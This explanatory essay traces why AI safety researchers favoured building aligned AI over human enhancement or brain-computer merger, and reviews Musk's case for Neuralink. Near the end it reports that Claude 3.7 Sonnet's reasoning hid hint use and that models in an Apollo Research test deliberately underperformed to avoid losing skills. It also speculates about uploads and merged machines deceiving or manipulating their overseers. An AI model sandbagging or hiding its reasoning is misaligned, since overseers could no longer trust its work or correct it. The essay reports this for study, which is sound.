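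### Values that change with the brain

A kind person might not stay kind after enhancement. Danaher suggests that a super-rational human might become an anti-natalist, someone who believes it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and conclude that the best outcome is for humanity to end. They might reach this conclusion without turning cruel, by taking an ordinary dislike of suffering much further than anyone else would.

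Brain damage can also change someone's character without the person reasoning their way to the change, and an implant might do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends largely on the method. An extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and gradually grew together with it might leave a person roughly human, with their original values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could change how the brain itself works. They also mention the roboticist Kevin Warwick's suggestion that even smaller differences might give people "cyborg values" unlike those of other humans.

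Safety also depends on the size of the change. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius. People that intelligent already exist, and their values, good and bad, are recognisably human. He warns that nobody understands the extremes of human ability very well, but enhancement on this scale is still much safer than creating a mind a million times more capable than any that has existed.

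Nobody could know how a large change to a mind would affect its values until someone had made the change. Animal experiments would show little about a person's loyalty or sense of justice, so the first real test would be on a human patient. Asking that patient afterwards might not help, because someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new ones. Benson-Tilsen also lists the possibility that society would be worse at instilling values in people far more intelligent than everyone else, and worse at noticing when they were mistaken or lying.

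Uploading offers a partial answer, because researchers could modify a copy of an uploaded mind, watch how it behaved, and go back to the original if they disliked the result. Sotala and Yampolskiy count this among the advantages of uploads. But the copy would presumably be a person who wished to go on living, so such experiments could be cruel. The experiments would also reveal only the faults that researchers knew how to look for. If the copy knew that researchers would delete it for giving the wrong answers, it would have a good reason to give whatever answers they wanted.

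Chalmers suggests slowing down by making the first systems above the human level strongly dislike creating further systems, so that people would have time to study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this "very far from foolproof". An enhanced person could promise not to enhance themselves again for ten years, but keeping the promise would depend on the values that people were worried about.

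Designed AI faces this objection just as much. Chalmers says that good values may not last through repeated improvement, whether a system is human-based or not. In a crisis, for instance, a well-meaning mind might have to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. One practical advantage of designed AI is that developers can test it millions of times without first operating on anybody. One participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group argued that designers could also trace a machine's values, which nobody can do with a brain. That would be true if programmers had written out the machine's goals, but developers train today's systems on data and often cannot say exactly what goals those systems have acquired.

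### The people who go first

Even if enhancement left everyone's values intact, the first people to have it would gain power over the rest. Vinge conceded that this might create a "sinister elite", and Hibbard asked which of us would merge first. The philosopher Susan Schneider told the science writer John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she feared a "digital divide of the mind". Enhancement could also harm the people who received it. In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), the philosopher Cody Turner and Schneider write that schools, governments or employers might require people to have chips and then collect data through the chips.

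Benson-Tilsen lists a less obvious danger that does not require anyone to be selfish. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might make the same mistakes and be slow to notice them. Everyone else might trust them too much because they were usually right. They could then persuade society to let them build a dangerous AI, sincerely believing they knew what they were doing.

The obvious way to prevent a monopoly on enhancement is to let everyone have the technology. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access in his analysis because he thinks that reserving enhancement for morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. But open access would rule out the most comforting version of augmentation, in which someone chooses a morally good person to enhance. Enhanced people would have the same mixture of characters as ordinary people do.

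Sotala and Yampolskiy consider the opposite plan, in which a small group of researchers upload themselves and run much faster than everyone else. At a thousand times human speed, they would have about nineteen years to think for every week outside. They could use the time to work out how to make AI safe before anybody else built a dangerous system. But they would have tremendous power, so they would need to be extremely trustworthy, and the rest of humanity would have very little time to notice if they were not.

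This objection also applies to aligned AI, at least if it serves its owners. A company with the only obedient superintelligence could do whatever its directors wanted, and they might be no better than the first enhanced people. But a mistake would be harder to reverse with an enhanced person, who would have rights and deserve them. A government could order a company to shut down a machine, if the machine didn't prevent it, but it could hardly order surgeons to remove part of a person's mind.

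### Replacing a mind in stages

Kurzweil expected the machine part of a merged mind to eventually do nearly all of its thinking. Whether such a mind would still have human goals depends on how the change happened. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines doctors replacing the brain of a man named Dave with silicon circuits, 1 per cent at a time, over 100 months. Each circuit gives the same outputs as the part it replaces, so Dave behaves as he would have with his old brain.

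Dave's brain is 1 per cent artificial after one month, 50 per cent after fifty and 99 per cent after ninety-nine. His genes and experiences organised his brain in a way that determines his goals, and the circuits preserve that organisation throughout. If he loved his sister before the first operation, he will still act as if he loves her after the ninety-ninth.

This Dave is no more intelligent than he was. Silicon might let him think faster, but he would have the same ideas in the same order, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". To keep up with a superintelligence, he would need parts that do what his old brain could not, and his old brain would have nothing for those parts to copy.

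Suppose instead that Dave keeps his whole brain and connects it to a machine that continues to grow. Processing is only a rough measure of thought, but it gives a sense of how his position changes.

| Artificial share of processing | Size of machine part | What the machine part does | What fixes the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About a hundredth of the brain | Remembers names and does sums | Dave's brain |
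| 50 per cent | Equal to the brain | Finds facts and suggests plans for Dave to choose from | Dave's brain, but the machine influences it by choosing what to suggest |
| 90 per cent | 9 times the brain | Makes most plans and carries out routine ones alone | The machine's goals, except where Dave understands a plan well enough to overrule it |
| 99 per cent | 99 times the brain | Decides almost everything and can predict what Dave will approve | The machine's goals, which may or may not include doing what Dave wants |

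Dave might not notice when he lost control. At 50 per cent he still makes every final choice, but if the machine picks the ten plans he sees out of a million, it has already done most of the choosing. By 99 per cent it knows him well enough to present any plan in a way he will like. He could feel he was getting everything he wanted while the machine pursued something else.

Hugo de Garis, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, concluded that merger is pointless because the biological part of such a mind would be insignificant and the whole would differ negligibly from a pure AI. That goes a little too far, because a small part of a system can direct a much larger one. The hypothalamus, a brain region about the size of an almond, can set a whole person to work on finding food, and one per cent of Dave's mind could direct the other ninety-nine in the same way.

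But the hypothalamus can do this because evolution built the rest of the brain to respond to it. Dave's machine would have to treat his wishes as decisive even when it could easily ignore them, and help him form those wishes without manipulating him. A machine that does this is an aligned AI, so merger cannot replace the work of building one. The later stages of merger require that work to have already succeeded, and even then the merged mind could go wrong because of Dave's own faults.

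Someone who favours merger might answer that Dave does not need to solve the whole problem at once. At first the machine is weaker than he is, so he can supervise and correct it. It also needs to serve only one person, who is always there to give feedback, which may be easier than serving humanity. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that uploads might even help with alignment, because an AI could learn a person's goals directly from the uploaded brain. These are real advantages, but the early stages are also the least dangerous. Experience with a machine weaker than Dave might not show how it would behave once it was ninety-nine times the size of his brain. And if the machine serves only Dave, everyone else still has to trust him.

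Dave could try a third method, in which doctors replace each part of his brain with an improved one. His goals would then depend partly on how his original brain was organised and partly on what the designers of the new parts had done. Values do not really come in percentages, but a calculation shows why making the changes gradually is not enough to preserve them. If each operation preserved 99 per cent of his values and the losses accumulated, only about 37 per cent would remain after ninety-nine operations. To keep 90 per cent, each operation would have to preserve about 99.9 per cent. Dave and his friends might see nothing wrong from one month to the next, even as he became someone he would once have feared.

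Competition might push people towards the less careful methods. Bostrom, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, has speculated that people might hand over more and more of their abilities to external modules that are not conscious. Those who accepted modules that changed their values could gain large advantages over those who refused. People who kept their biological brains in charge would also fall behind if those brains slowed the whole system down.

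### Whether the person survives

Dave would also want to know whether he would survive the process. Chalmers divides this into two questions, whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers considers what could happen to Dave's consciousness while doctors replace the parts of his brain with exact working copies. It might vanish suddenly, but then a single neuron could make the difference between a rich mental life and none, which seems very unlikely. It might instead fade gradually, so that at some point Dave would see only in black and white but still describe colours and insist that nothing had changed. Roger Penrose had feared something like this when he criticised Moravec, but Chalmers finds it implausible that a normally functioning mind could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that Dave would most likely stay conscious throughout.

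People can be very wrong about their experience, as when a patient blinded by brain damage insists that they can see. But such patients have an injury that affects how they think, while Dave's new circuits do everything his neurons did. Chalmers's argument is good, but it is not a proof. He also assumes that a computer can copy each part exactly, which Penrose denied.

Even if an upload of Dave is conscious, it might not be Dave. Suppose doctors scan him without harming him and start the upload the next day. There are now two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to think that BioDave is the original and should keep Dave's house. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn the copy into Dave. This suggests that uploading that destroys the brain is a kind of death.

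Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. Replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain does not seem to kill him. If he is the same person after each operation as before it, he must be the same person after all of them. One objection is that small steps can add up to a large difference, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time, and that survival might also be a matter of degree. Chalmers is unsure whether people would survive sudden uploading but reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading.

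Philosophers disagree on such questions. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that personal identity depends on psychology, and 17 per cent favoured a biological view. The survey also asked whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys them and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, and 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. It did not ask about uploading.

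Turner and Schneider apply this disagreement to "Merge", a product that a clinic might sell in 2045. Over five years, it would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud. If a person is essentially a brain and body, Merge kills the customer. If a person is a soul, survival depends on whether the soul stays with the enhanced brain. On the psychological view, the customer may survive, but only if memories and personality continue without too sharp a break. If the self is an illusion, there was never anyone to survive, so people should decide whether to use Merge on other grounds.

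In a Financial Times article reported by Futurism's *Scientist*, Schneider warned more bluntly that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind". She and Turner reject the popular idea that a mind is a program and can therefore move to new hardware. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a mind exists in time and makes things happen. But a defender of the idea can reply that a running program also exists in time and makes things happen. Schneider and Turner's argument counts against identifying Dave with a file, but not against identifying him with a process that could continue on silicon.

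Turner and Schneider are more hopeful about testing for consciousness. Schneider proposes a "chip test", in which doctors replace part of a patient's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience has disappeared. If the patient reports a loss, that kind of chip has failed. The test would be much less informative about a chip that copied the old part perfectly, because the patient would report no change whether or not any experience was missing. They accept that no such test could settle who the patient is, since even a copy would remember being the original. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute to customers, as drug companies must explain medical risks.

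Survival and safety are different matters. Dave might survive every operation and still become dangerous, just as a gentle child can grow into a cruel adult and remain the same person. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that Dave would survive even a complete change of mental architecture, if each stage followed naturally from the one before. An upload that was not Dave, or was not even conscious, might still keep his values and protect people from a hostile AI, so Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider personal identity very relevant to the danger from AI. It matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to take part in the future by merging, because they might not survive the process even if it made the future safer for others.

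## Why did safety researchers turn to building aligned AI instead?

Safety researchers turned to building aligned AI mainly because they expected AI to overtake people before anyone could enhance a human brain far enough to matter. They also thought that enhanced people would still have to deal with AI systems that others had built, so enhancement could not replace making AI safe. Enhancement was also harder to test, since a researcher can test a new program in an afternoon, while testing a new kind of brain may require surgery and regulatory approval and take twenty years. Safety researchers made all these arguments in print. Money, reputation and the success of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, probably mattered too, especially after 2014, but the evidence for their influence is mostly indirect.

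### Yudkowsky's first choice

Yudkowsky was at first interested in both human enhancement and AI. By September 1998, he had written guides to raising intelligence through brain surgery. In a mailing list message that month, he explained why he still expected AI to come first (Yudkowsky, 1998). He argued that the surgery needed years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. Each round of enhancement also takes two steps, because enhanced people must invent a better treatment and then apply it to a brain, whereas an AI that can rewrite its own program needs only one. If every round had to begin with infants, about five rounds would fit in a century.

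Two days earlier, on the same list, Yudkowsky (1998) had written that the first people with enhanced brains "will just create AIs", because it is easier to design a new mind than to untangle one that evolved. If so, successful enhancement would bring AI sooner but would not settle whether that AI was safe.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts below the human level and repeatedly redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and hoped a superintelligence would arrive in time to prevent a war fought with it. He was not yet looking for protection from AI, and in July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to get AI built.

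Yudkowsky preferred AI to enhancement before he made the danger of AI his main subject. He at first treated his forecast that AI would arrive before enhancement as a reason to build AI quickly, and only later as a reason to worry. He had not reached the forecast by comparing ways to protect people from AI, though that does not make it wrong.

He was also still interested in enhancing human brains. In September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that a broadband link between one person and a computer could easily be worth whatever it cost, because "sometimes one mind is enough". The Institute's public statement still mentioned brain enhancement and direct links to computers, as well as AI, as possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence when Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied it into a blog post.

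Concern about AI itself became prominent in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for the friendly, self-improving machine that Kurzweil would later doubt. He thought people should take on this task before any comparable one, because a friendly AI could help them manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly.

Yudkowsky also argued that delay would increase the danger. The more computing power researchers have, the less ingenuity they need to build an AI, but making it friendly takes understanding, which faster chips do not provide. People with less and less skill would therefore be able to build AI, including people who had no idea how to make it safe. He put the doubling time of computing power at a couple of years. At that rate, chips would be about a thousand times faster by the time a child born in 2001 turned twenty, so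 even a perfect method of enhancement would have produced its first researchers late.

This reasoning assumes that nobody can hold AI back while biologists catch up. Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough for anyone to say "we". He suggested that people who believed in a worldwide ban on AI should first try to ban nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

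### The case against waiting for better brains

Yudkowsky (2006) made his fullest case against relying on enhancement in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an academic book published in 2008. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite.

Yudkowsky took as his example an extreme plan in which people refuse to build AI until they have scanned somebody's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgraded the result into a superintelligence. To simulate a brain in that much detail, they would need a computer far more powerful than the brain itself. They would already have had years of detailed pictures of working neural circuits. To improve the upload, they would also have to understand how the brain's main functions produce intelligence. Somebody could build an AI with part of this hardware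 and knowledge long before all of it was available. Yudkowsky compared the plan to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird, when it would be easier to build the jet first and then use it to upgrade the bird.

Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain "is not end-user-modifiable". Evolution had no reason to make brains easy for their owners to improve, and their parts work only within narrow limits. A shift in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can be enough to trigger schizophrenia, so an upgrade might make someone more intelligent and also insane. He thought an AI's designers could do better because they could plan for self-improvement from the start and build in wide margins of safety.

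Yudkowsky's point about brains has held up better than his point about AI. Today's leading systems are networks that were trained rather than designed part by part, and they are not obviously easier to modify safely than a brain. Yudkowsky warned against this possibility. He compared the early faith in trained neural networks to alchemy, and described a path to disaster in which researchers accumulate algorithms that work without knowing why they work. If people build AI this way, it loses much of the advantage he claimed for a designed mind.

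He also thought smaller enhancements would change little. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is a different task from raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range. If a treatment produces nobody more able than the most able people alive, he wrote, the time and effort might be better spent finding one of those people and setting them to work.

This argument is incomplete, because the number of highly intelligent people matters as well as the maximum intelligence. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145. If a whole generation scored 15 points higher, about one in 44 would, which is nearly seventeen times as many. Finding several hundred exceptional researchers to work on a problem would then be much easier. But it would still take a generation, and Yudkowsky's main objection was about time.

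He was less confident in all this than his later reputation might suggest. He said he had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive soon enough. He did not firmly believe that friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement. He wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found a method of enhancement that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

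Yudkowsky rejected leaving friendly AI alone in the hope that enhanced people would solve it later. If AI is much easier to achieve than enhancement, waiting could be fatal. If enhancement is much easier, enhanced people will arrive anyway and early work on friendly AI will have done no harm. Holding back could help only in a narrow range between these two cases. The argument is sound, but it shows only that some people should work on aligned AI, not that hardly anyone should work on enhancement. Yudkowsky said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans built a friendly AI before anyone else got the chance.

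### Bostrom on implants and on smarter people

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these questions to a much larger audience. Bostrom accepted that surgeons could connect brains to computers, but he doubted that healthy people would gain much. Implants can cause infections and bleeding, electrodes can move, and patients may think less clearly afterwards. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in their brains did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency and memory. Someone who can barely control their movements may accept such a loss, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large benefit.

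Bostrom did not see how brain implants would help much. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them, so a screen provides much of what an implant would. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could keep up. An implant that also did the extra thinking would amount to a human-level AI, which could just as well be outside the skull. People could not easily download knowledge from one another either. *SRG 4*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own format.

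Bostrom's argument mostly concerns getting information into the brain, but people are much slower at getting it out. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Institute, responded to this point in 2025 in "Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat, and that implants are a good path to pursue but "not a competitive path".

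Bostrom was more hopeful about biological enhancement, for example through genes. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a summary of the book in diagrams, he thought it might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself and might also speed up progress in AI. That speedup seems bad, since enhanced researchers would bring the danger closer.

He thought they would probably help more than they hurt. The control problem, his name for the problem of keeping a superintelligence from acting against its makers' wishes, seemed to him to depend on ability even more than AI research does, because people can't learn to control a superintelligence through repeated failures, as they can when doing AI research. He also expected more able people to see sooner why the problem matters.

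If AI would otherwise arrive before a solution to the control problem, enhancement can close the gap only by speeding up work on control more than AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that at present rates AI will take thirty years and solving the control problem will take forty-five. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AI still arrives seven and a half years too early. If it doubles the speed of AI research but triples the speed of work on control, both take fifteen years.

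That is less clear now than in 2014. Much alignment research has become experimental, and researchers learn from the mistakes of current models, as engineers in other fields learn from failures. Bostrom's point applies to the last step, when a model is powerful enough that people may not be able to recover from its first serious mistake.

### Other people's AI

Even if enhancement had arrived in time and worked perfectly, producing a few thousand brilliant, well-meaning people, others would still have been building AI. Yudkowsky thought that one hostile superintelligence might be enough to destroy everyone. In 2001 he compared producing one superintelligence after another to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of spades turns up. If each new superintelligence independently had a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile superintelligence would pass one half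 at the fourteenth.

The enhanced people would therefore have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, or build an aligned AI strong enough to protect people from dangerous ones. They would need political power as well as intelligence to stop everyone else, and building an aligned AI would require them to solve the alignment problem, which enhancement was supposed to avoid. Merger does not avoid it either, since the machine part of a merged mind would have to be aligned from the start.

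This argument is better than the one about speed in one respect, because it does not depend on predictions of when the technologies will arrive. But it counts only against enhancement as a substitute for alignment, not against enhancing the people who do alignment research, which is how Bostrom thought enhancement might help.

Aligned AI faces the same difficulty, because one company's well-behaved model does not restrain another company's bad one. Yudkowsky dealt with this by assuming that the first superintelligence would pull so far ahead that its character would settle the outcome for everyone. People would then need to get friendly AI right only once, but they would have to do it on the first try and before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. He said that without such a sudden jump, people should switch to making most AI systems friendly. So far no company has pulled far ahead,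 and several have models of roughly similar ability.

### Slow experiments and fast ones

Yudkowsky feared that regulators would not approve experiments on humans, that biology would take too long, and that even an enhanced genius would need years to learn a subject. Events have mostly supported him. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had edited their genes to protect them from HIV, not to make them more intelligent. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

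Uploading avoids some of these rules but has its own problems, which Benson-Tilsen lists in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but they know very little about processes that take more than five seconds, and thinking depends on those too. Testing the whole method from beginning to end would be extremely expensive. A partial success might also be a large step towards AI without giving anybody a safer mind.

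Researchers could test ideas more quickly on AI than on people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a good backflip was. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one each time. The system learned from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. If the method had failed, the researchers could have changed it and tried again the next morning. Someone who hopes to raise intelligence by editing embryos has to wait until the children are old enough to test.

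Alignment experiments that are easy to run attract researchers, who need results to finish a doctorate or keep a grant. But the easiest experiments are not always the most important. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose between video clips is harmless, and success is weak evidence about a system that can deceive that person. Easy experiments also helped the people who were making AI more powerful.

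### How one choice became a field

For its first decade the Institute was small and on the margins of academia. Yudkowsky complained in 2006 that AI researchers, embarrassed by their field's failed promises, thought it daring even to discuss human-level AI. Discussing the safety of smarter-than-human AI went two steps further.

The Institute was also close to people with very different hopes. In an article on Kurzweil and his followers, Scientific American described him as a director of the Singularity Institute. At the time, he was predicting that people would merge with machines and had just launched Singularity University. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted to set off an intelligence explosion as soon as possible. By 2010, the Institute's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from one, as he, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial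 Intelligence*.

In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University and said the new name would avoid confusion between the two. On his website, Yudkowsky gives another reason for avoiding the word "Singularity", which he says has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He adds that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the long-running doubling of computing power on which Kurzweil bases his forecasts.

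Academic publishers slowly accepted the subject. Springer published Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in a volume that included a reply from the philosopher Colin Allen. Journalists were harder to persuade. John Horgan's interview for Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, introduced Yudkowsky as an example of a smart person who believes preposterous things, alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus.

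Researchers may also have dropped enhancement because it sounded like eugenics, but this is an inference, and some of the evidence is against it. The biologist Julian Huxley, who did much to popularise the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, and researchers in a young field who wanted university posts had little to gain from the association. However, Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he wrote openly about selecting embryos for intelligence in the same book that made AI safety respectable. The connotations that Yudkowsky complained of apparently came from Kurzweil rather than from eugenics.

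Some critics deny that the field ever moved away. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of human-level AI, including work on its safety, inherited its ideals from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism. They show that many people moved between these movements. It is harder to show that this history determined which research people chose, since the arguments about speed could persuade someone who had never heard of transhumanism.

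The funding is easier to trace. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction based on Bostrom's book, reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million to study the danger and that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted the whole field to make it a central concern. The first grants from Musk's gift went to 37 research projects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why the foundation Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI capable of transforming the world would be developed within twenty years. This was again the argument about speed, but a cautious funder could accept this version because it relied on only a modest probability.

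By then deep learning had changed who was interested in AI safety. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. Other successes soon followed, giving safety researchers real systems to study. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. They wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. This is very direct evidence of a search for academic standing, but they were distancing themselves from talk of superintelligence, not from enhancement.

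Commercial success completed the shift to building aligned AI. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied a later version of the backflip method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November. Companies would now pay for alignment research because it made their products better, and nobody had a comparable reason to pay for enhancing alignment researchers.

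Institutions explain why so many researchers turned to aligned AI better than they explain why the turn began. Yudkowsky chose AI when there was hardly any money or prestige in it. Most of those who came after 2015 already worked in machine learning and asked how to make it safe, probably without ever comparing that work with using brain surgery or genetics to amplify human intelligence.

### Was the turn a mistake?

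In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that more capable people would probably lower the danger from AI. One of his reasons is that Yudkowsky himself now regards enhancement as a main way out, provided that somebody first delays AI. Critics of the turn to aligned AI can add that Yudkowsky's belief that enhanced people would come too late discouraged the work that might have brought them sooner. If researchers had started a serious programme of genetic enhancement in 2001 and it had worked within five years, the first children would be about twenty now.

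A harsher criticism is that the turn to building aligned AI brought AI closer. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but two of DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Institute's conference. If Altman was partly right, acting on the forecast that AI would come first helped to make it come true.

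Still, it is hard to believe the order would have been reversed. The researchers who won the image contest in 2012 were trying to recognise images, and they used chips from the video game industry. AI had many sponsors who did not care about Yudkowsky's arguments, while human enhancement had few sponsors and faced legal barriers.

Progress since then has strongly favoured the argument about speed, even though Yudkowsky got the dates and the method wrong. In 2000 he thought that a seed AI would need brilliant original programming and could not come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, but that is roughly how AI has advanced. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the best model had reached about an hour, and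 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models have gone well beyond an hour. The tasks were mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, so they do not cover everything people do.

A child conceived this month will turn eighteen in 2045. If AI progress slowed tomorrow to a fifth of the pace that METR measured, the length of the tasks models can complete would still double about every three years. Over eighteen years it would grow 64-fold, from a day's work to about three months' work. Unless governments stop or sharply slow AI development, genetic enhancement cannot now come before superintelligence. No implant or drug has yet made a healthy adult much more intelligent.

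But researchers could be right that AI would win the race and still fail to make it safe. In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the effort of building the rest of it. That now looks very optimistic. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only about a quarter of the time, so supervisors cannot rely on this reasoning to learn why a model gave its answer.

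Many researchers also hope that AI will do much of the remaining alignment work, but the early evidence for this is also mixed. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and told them in a document that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Several models gave wrong answers on purpose. If a model did the same with safety research, its supervisors could mistake deliberately poor work for its best.

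## How did the merger argument become a reason to build brain implants?

Merger became a reason to build brain implants when Elon Musk concluded that nobody would stop superintelligence and that people would have to connect to it to keep up. Kurzweil had expected merger to happen as technology improved. Musk feared it would come too late, and he founded Neuralink in 2016 to speed it up. Sam Altman published a version of the argument in 2017 and has since co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs. Both men also lead companies that build advanced AI.

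### Musk's case for Neuralink

In 2015, before he recommended merger, Musk told Tim Urban, who writes the website Wait But Why, that in his "honest opinion" people should not build superintelligent AI. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no impact, so he would try to help develop it in a good way. Urban described the plan in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, which he published on Wait But Why in April 2017.

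OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had helped to found in 2015, was half of the plan. At the time, it intended to publish its discoveries so that no single inventor could monopolise AI. Musk said it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's planet, Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. Neuralink, the other half, would connect each person to an AI so closely that the AI felt like part of them, and "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would then decide the future together.

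Musk thinks people have already begun to merge with machines. In his account, the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, produces urges, and the cortex works out how to satisfy them. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that helps the cortex, which is why he called people "already a cyborg" in an August 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*).

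He argues that the obstacle is how slowly people send information out. Someone typing on a phone, for example, moves only two thumbs. He estimated that people average less than one bit per second, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words or word fragments in one. His estimate counts each word as one bit, when a word carries perhaps ten, but the order of magnitude is right. At ten bits per word, a person who speaks 16,000 words a day still averages under two bits per second.

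Musk told Urban that an AI would "just go by itself" if people were too slow to talk to, and that the more separate it was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a tight enough connection, he said, "it would be you". This is very close to Kurzweil's "it will be us", except that for Musk it is true only if the connection is fast enough.

Judging by Musk's own figures, faster communication would not be enough. He told Fridman that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, a person communicating at bits per second would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. At that rate, a person would need eleven and a half days to send what the AI sends in one second. That is far less than the nearly 32,000 years needed at one bit per second, but the AI would still spend almost all its time waiting. When Urban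 raised a similar doubt about the speed of human thought, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

People could also produce more output without thinking more. Musk accepted that condensing an idea into a few words may help people find what matters in it. He expected people with faster connections to become more verbose, much as programs became bloated once computers had plenty of memory.

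A faster connection could give an AI more information about what people want, but it would not make the AI care. Later in the interview, Musk said that a much higher output rate could "better align collective human will with AI" (quoted in Muskwiki's *Human AI symbiosis*). He thought people might be useful to AI as a "source of will", much as the limbic system is to the cortex, which is far more intelligent but still works mainly to please it.

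Musk's example was sex, which people pursue with great ingenuity, mostly without wanting children. But the example counts against him, since sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and the cortex learned to satisfy it without producing any. An AI might likewise learn to make people feel satisfied without giving them what they had wanted.

Musk also expects the AI's ideas to feel like the person's own. Someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", just as people say that they, not their limbic systems, are hungry. Urban found this hard to imagine and kept picturing an outside voice. In the same article, he warned that a hacker might change how someone voted without the person knowing. The closeness Musk wants would make this danger worse, because people can't supervise an AI whose suggestions they mistake for their own thoughts.

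Giving everyone an AI might prevent one person from dominating the rest, but only if each user controlled their own AI. But Musk imagined the AI running in the cloud, where whoever owned the data centres could alter or switch off millions of people's AIs at once.

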